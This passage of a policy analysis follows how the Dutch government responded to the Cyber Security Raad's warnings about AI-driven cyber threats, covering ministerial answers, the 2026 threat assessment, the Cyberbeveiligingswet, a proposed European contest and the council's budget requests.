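A contest would not by itself make Europe less dependent. The American finalists relied on commercial language models from American companies, and European teams that want to win will do the same unless the rules forbid it. A ban may lead to worse tools, so the organisers would have to decide whether they care more about independence or the quality of the tools.

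Another difficulty is that two years, though quick for research, is slow for this field. The flaws that such tools find also remain dangerous until someone installs the fix, and the firms slowest to update are unlikely to enter a competition. The Dutch manifesto group plans a quicker pilot, in which organisations from government and industry supply real cases and test environments for new defensive tools.

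The idea has nevertheless advanced since March. In May a group of professors and researchers at Dutch universities published an open letter, with the council's support, calling for a European contest. Security Delta's *Call* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers at European universities had backed it. The group uses the same abbreviation as DARPA's contest, AIxCC, and clearly has that contest in mind as a model. It wants teams to study what AI can do for attackers, now and in future, and to build defensive systems. Above all, it wants Europe to gain the necessary experts. The European Commission has since announced an EU Grand Challenge on AI for cybersecurity, but presents it as a way to help the European market grow. These aims can conflict. A contest meant to train experts should admit inexperienced teams and publish everything they learn, including from failures, but a company that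 hopes to sell its entry would rather keep the details private.

### Criminals and citizens

On 30 November the council addressed AI again, in an advisory report on protecting citizens from cybercrime. Each year about 2.5 million people in the Netherlands fall victim to online crime, including fraud, threats and hacking. The council expects criminals' use of AI to increase that number, according to Times of Suriname's *Consument vaker slachtoffer van cybercrime*, a reprint of a Dutch news report.

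The government relies mainly on information campaigns that teach people to spot fakes. But council member Eppo van Nispen tot Sevenaer said that AI has made fake websites and phishing messages almost impossible to distinguish from real ones, so nobody can expect people to check every link themselves. Nieuws.nl's *CSR* (2026) lists some of the fourteen recommendations, including blocking phishing links automatically and removing malicious .nl domain names faster. In January the council was still putting much of its hope in citizens who know the risks and take basic precautions.

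This argument is stronger than the one in March. A filter that blocks fraudulent web addresses works regardless of how well the email is written, so it keeps working as the forgeries improve. However, AI also makes it easy to put up new fake sites faster than anyone can add them to a list. The measures would be worth taking even if the council were wrong about AI, because people fell for phishing long before language models could write it.

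## How has the government responded?

No formal cabinet reply to either of the council's AI letters has turned up in the parliamentary papers or on the council's site. The government has taken several steps on AI and cybersecurity since March 2026, and some resemble what the council asked for. But where ministers explained these steps, they cited motions in parliament, EU law or the threat itself. There is little evidence that the letters led to any of the steps.

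### A reply for small firms, none for AI

Ministers did reply to the Cyber Security Raad's *Verkleinen van de cyberweerbaarheidskloof* (2024), the advice on small businesses that the justice minister had requested. The reply took almost six months, and the council published it in December 2024. According to the Cyber Security Raad's *Nieuwsbrief* (2024), the minister of Economic Affairs explained at length which steps government and business had taken or planned to meet the nine recommendations. The minister also pointed to an existing programme with the police and business that would run until 2026.

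Such a reply is weak evidence that the advice influenced policy, since officials can easily list work they were already doing under the council's recommendations. But it does let the council and parliament see which recommendations a minister accepted and ask a year later what was done about them.

Nobody had requested the AI letters, which may explain the lack of a response. The 2023 letter was also meant to inform, so it hardly needed an answer. The lack of a response to the March 2026 letter is harder to excuse, because the council asked two members of the government for concrete steps before the end of the year.

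### After the 2023 letter

On 22 December 2023, a week after the council's first letter, State Secretary Van Huffelen of the interior ministry sent parliament a letter on digitalisation (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). Its introduction mentions generative AI as a technology that will increase the impact of digitalisation. The harms it gives as examples are misleading information and discriminatory algorithms, not cyberattacks. The choice of examples is weak evidence about the council's influence, because a week is too short to change a yearly update with nine annexes.

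The vision on generative AI is a slightly better test of how the government responded to the advice. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2024) and two other ministries presented it on 18 January 2024 as their answer to a motion that parliament had adopted in April 2023, eight months before the council wrote its advice. Companies, universities, AI developers and citizens helped draft the vision.

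The covering letter raises one of the same concerns as the council did that year, that generative AI makes disinformation easier to produce and spread. It also warns that the Netherlands depends largely on language models from outside Europe. But its overview of risks, which runs from bias and copyright to jobs and energy use, omits convincing phishing and the large-scale exploitation of vulnerabilities, the two dangers the council had named. Its closest reference to them is a remark that generative AI could disrupt vital processes. Concern about disinformation was so widespread in 2023 that the overlap is not evidence that ministers had used the council's letter.

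### The ministers' answers on Mythos

On 24 April 2026, a month after the council sent its second letter to Justice Minister David van Weel and State Secretary Aerts, two members of parliament sent them twelve questions about the news that Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong cyber capabilities, might have fallen into the wrong hands. Van Weel and Aerts replied on 1 June, too late for the parliamentary round table on cybersecurity for which the members had wanted the answers. Although the questions were an obvious occasion to discuss the letter, the reply didn't mention it or the council.

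They agreed with much of its diagnosis, including that flaws are being abused sooner after they are discovered. They did not think the danger came from one model, because freely available models are getting close to it and much of what an AI system can do comes from the "harness", the software around the model. They based the point about the harness on leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

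The members also asked whether the government should get access to Mythos to find and close holes in its own systems. The ministers advised restraint, for three reasons:

1. Research suggests that defenders can often find flaws without the most advanced models.
2. The supplier decides who gets access and on what terms, so using such a model can increase dependence on a company outside Europe.
3. Public bodies can search for flaws with AI safely, provided they do not tie themselves to one supplier.

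The first and third reasons support starting immediately with other models, but the ministers named no programme that does this. The second reason, the risk of dependence, soon looked stronger. In mid-June the American government temporarily barred Anthropic from giving companies and people outside the United States access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the NCTV later reported in its threat assessment. A ministry that relied on such a model every day would have been in trouble. But vulnerabilities that a ministry has already found and fixed stay fixed when it loses access to the model. The risk of dependence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a model permanently than against using one for a few months to search intensively for vulnerabilities.

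The proposal in the answers that comes closest to the "knowledge leap" the council wanted is an independent AI safety institute. A government team called the Digitale Doetank was to explore setting one up until September 2026, with the British institute as an example. If the institute could test new models itself, it would give the country much of the expertise the council found missing. But the ministers traced the idea to a September 2025 motion for an independent AI council, half a year before the letter. It is still unclear whether the cabinet will set up the institute.

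The ministers wanted to wait before introducing new rules for AI companies. They considered it too early to judge whether the AI Act's obligations for the most capable models work.

### AI in the strategy, or only in the warnings?

The council's first request in March was for the government to include AI-driven threats in its strategies and policies. The request was reasonable because the national strategy, the NLCS, came out a month before ChatGPT.

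The cabinet had recently decided not to change the cybersecurity strategy. In November 2025, officials told the minister that the strategy's action plan did not need changing for now, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Voortgangsrapportage Nederlandse Cybersecuritystrategie (NLCS) 2025 en Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland (CSBN) 2025* (2025). The council, which had also looked at the plan, found broad support for the goals but had some concerns about their execution. Some members wanted to recalibrate the strategy so that it could adapt more easily. The officials left that to a mid-term evaluation by the research centre WODC, due in early 2026. The cabinet then told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that carrying out the existing strategy and two new EU laws was urgent.

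This order of priorities is defensible, because officials who rewrite a strategy every year have less time to carry it out. But it predates the letter, and there is no clear sign that it has changed. On 6 November 2026 parliament received a letter about the strategy's progress, together with the new threat assessment. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026 en Voortgang Nederlandse Cybersecuritystrategie* (2026), as republished on the parliamentary papers site 1848.nl, opens by warning that a cyber incident serious enough to disrupt society will happen eventually.

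AI is the main theme of the threat assessment, the CSBN 2026, which is subtitled "AI accelerates, deepens and broadens the threat". The NCTV says it is the first edition to show that attackers use AI. They mostly use it in a supporting role, to find flaws and write malware. Some malware also queries an AI model during the attack, as the Russian-linked LameHug did.

The NCTV also concluded that Dutch organisations are not sufficiently prepared for AI, which is similar to the council's claim in March. The council blamed a lack of AI expertise, but the NCTV gave an explanation that is more convincing for most organisations. It described organisations that still lack basic protection and install updates too late, even when attackers are already using the flaw and the NCSC has warned them. It attributed this to a shortage of money and staff, and to directors who do not take charge.

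Seven public bodies issued a joint statement in September with the same emphasis. Four of them also have people on the council, and AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026) lists the other three as the NCSC, the military intelligence service MIVD and CIO Rijk, the central government's information office. Esther van Beurden, the deputy head of the NCTV, said in NPO Radio 1's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor cyberaanvallen door AI* that AI was developing faster than expected. The seven bodies recommended three immediate actions, which NCSC-NL summarised as getting the basics in order, asking whether the current level of security is still appropriate, and taking signals about AI seriously.

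This advice is sensible, but the seven bodies addressed it to the leaders of public and private organisations, urging them to free up resources. The council had asked ministers to act, and the NCSC's summary contains no new commitment from the government itself.

The statement and the CSBN agree with the council, but that alone does not show that the council influenced them. Kuipers heads the NCTV and co-chairs the council, so either body may have persuaded the other, or both may have drawn on the same incident reports. Given how much happened in 2026, the NCTV would surely have written about AI even without the council's letter.

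The cabinet has also mentioned AI in at least one policy paper. In a September letter on its approach to cybercrime, it wrote that criminals' use of AI increases the risk of becoming a victim (1848.nl, *Voortgangsbrief integrale aanpak cybercrime*, 2026). Read literally, this goes some way towards the council's first request, but it does not show that anyone changed a plan.

A parliamentary debate in November, five days after the CSBN appeared, suggests that not much has changed. Ouafa Oualhadj of the governing party D66 asked about companies' cyber resilience and wanted more urgency. Other members talked mostly about strategic autonomy, raw materials and electric buses from China. Minister Herbert kept to the existing approach and agreed, after some pressure, to talk to companies about their security, according to Reijner (2026), in *Cyberdreiging neemt volgens NCTV toe, minister houdt vast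 aan aanpak*.

### What the Cyberbeveiligingswet requires

The strongest obligations come from the Cyberbeveiligingswet, which was in preparation long before the March letter and took effect on 15 August 2026. Its duty of care requires organisations in a number of sectors, including government, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to control the risks to their networks.

Van Weel and Aerts explained in June how a general duty like this covers AI. The level of protection has to match the risks an organisation faces, so if new technology changes those risks, the organisation has to do more. For example, monthly software updates may have been appropriate for a hospital when attackers needed weeks to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working break-in. If AI lets them do it in a day, the same routine may no longer meet the standard, even though the law hasn't changed.

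If the NCSC alerts a hospital to a flaw in the software its doctors use to log in from home, the decree that works out the law in detail requires the hospital to assess whether it needs to change or add to its security measures. The hospital must also have policies for analysing risks and handling incidents, and it must look after the security of its supply chain, which makes it partly responsible for weaknesses at its suppliers. Government bodies have to apply the existing information security standard for the public sector, and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure supervises them.

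As the ministers described the duty, the hospital has to assess a warning, but they mentioned no deadline for acting on it. An organisation could follow a careful procedure and still act too late. Supervisors will have to work out in practice how fast organisations must respond to AI-driven attacks, and they have had less than four months to do so.

The law also gives the least help to the organisations most threatened by large-scale attacks. The NCTV pointed out that small and medium-sized firms have fewer legal duties than large providers of essential services and get less government support. It doubted that they could improve their defences on their own. Large customers must secure their supply chains, so they may force some small suppliers to improve, but a bakery or a local accountant will often be outside those chains.

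### Dutch companies and a European contest

The council's second request was for strategic investment in Dutch companies that work on AI and cybersecurity. No such investment has come to light. In their June answers, Van Weel and Aerts repeatedly raised the risk of depending on non-European suppliers, but announced no money for Dutch alternatives. It is unclear whether the coalition agreement or the budget contains money that such companies could use.

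The council's third request, political support for a European Grand Challenge, has seen the most progress, though through the European Commission. The Commission has announced a contest, and the professors' open letter of May may have influenced that decision, but DARPA's example and the wish to strengthen the European market were reason enough. The council had asked Dutch ministers for their backing, but no public pledge from the Dutch, German or French government has surfaced.

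The cabinet does have a place to give it. On 7 July the Commission presented a broader plan, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm's summary *Commission presents Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several measures:

- The EU agency ENISA will write guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in defence, with a version for smaller firms.
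- The Commission and the member states will work with ENISA and industry to update the way they handle vulnerabilities.
- ENISA will start a campaign to speed up security fixes for open-source software on which critical infrastructure relies, using AI to help the people who maintain it.

The campaign could do more for Dutch security than a contest, at least in the short term. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and finding more flaws helps little if they don't have time to fix them.

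The Ministry of Justice and Security leads on this plan in the Netherlands, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a copy of the standard paper in which the cabinet informs parliament about a Commission proposal. The same ministry provides the council's secretariat, so the council already has a link to the responsible officials if it wants the Dutch government to support its contest in Brussels.

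### Money asked and money granted

The council has put a price on its advice four times since 2021, usually when a new cabinet was on its way. The amounts seem to jump around:

| Year | Sum requested | Kind of sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €833 million | total for a programme of several years | an overall approach to cyber resilience |
| 2023 | about €200 million | per year | cybersecurity under the next cabinet |
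| 2024 | €200 million, rising to €550 million | per year, with the higher sum from 2028 | carrying out the NLCS |
| 2026 | €690 million | per year, after a gradual increase | the NLCS and several wider priorities |

In 2021, the minister of Justice and Security asked the council what the next cabinet period would require. Security Management reported at the time that the €833 million was the total on top of existing budgets. Spread evenly over a normal four-year term, that is about €208 million a year, almost the same as the 2023 request. By this rough measure, the council's yearly request had more than tripled by 2026.

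Even the yearly sums cover different things. According to Privacy-Web, the 2024 figures were for carrying out the NLCS and started at €200 million for 2025. The 2026 request also covers digital autonomy, which includes European alternatives for cloud services and AI. Each request was for money on top of what the government was already spending, so if spending rose between two requests, the second does not simply repeat the first. Prices have also risen.

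The outgoing cabinet contributed roughly half of what the council had wanted for 2024. That was a substantial share given that the council's advice is not binding, although ministries had their own reasons to want the money. It is not clear how much of the requested €690 million the new cabinet has granted. In November, the NCTV still listed a lack of money among the causes of weak security.

Even if the government had granted the full amount, less than four per cent of it would have been explicitly for AI. By far the largest item in the breakdown that the Cyber Security Raad gave Letschert was €513 million for the resilience of government, vital infrastructure and business. Much of that sum would also help against AI-driven attacks, so the breakdown is more consistent with the alarm in the March letter than it appears to be.

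The council also asked for €60 million a year to protect citizens against cybercrime and advised the new cabinet to set money aside for recommendations the council had not yet written. Nieuws.nl reported that the council has since sent those recommendations to Van Weel in a full advisory report. The government gave a detailed answer to this kind of advice in 2024.
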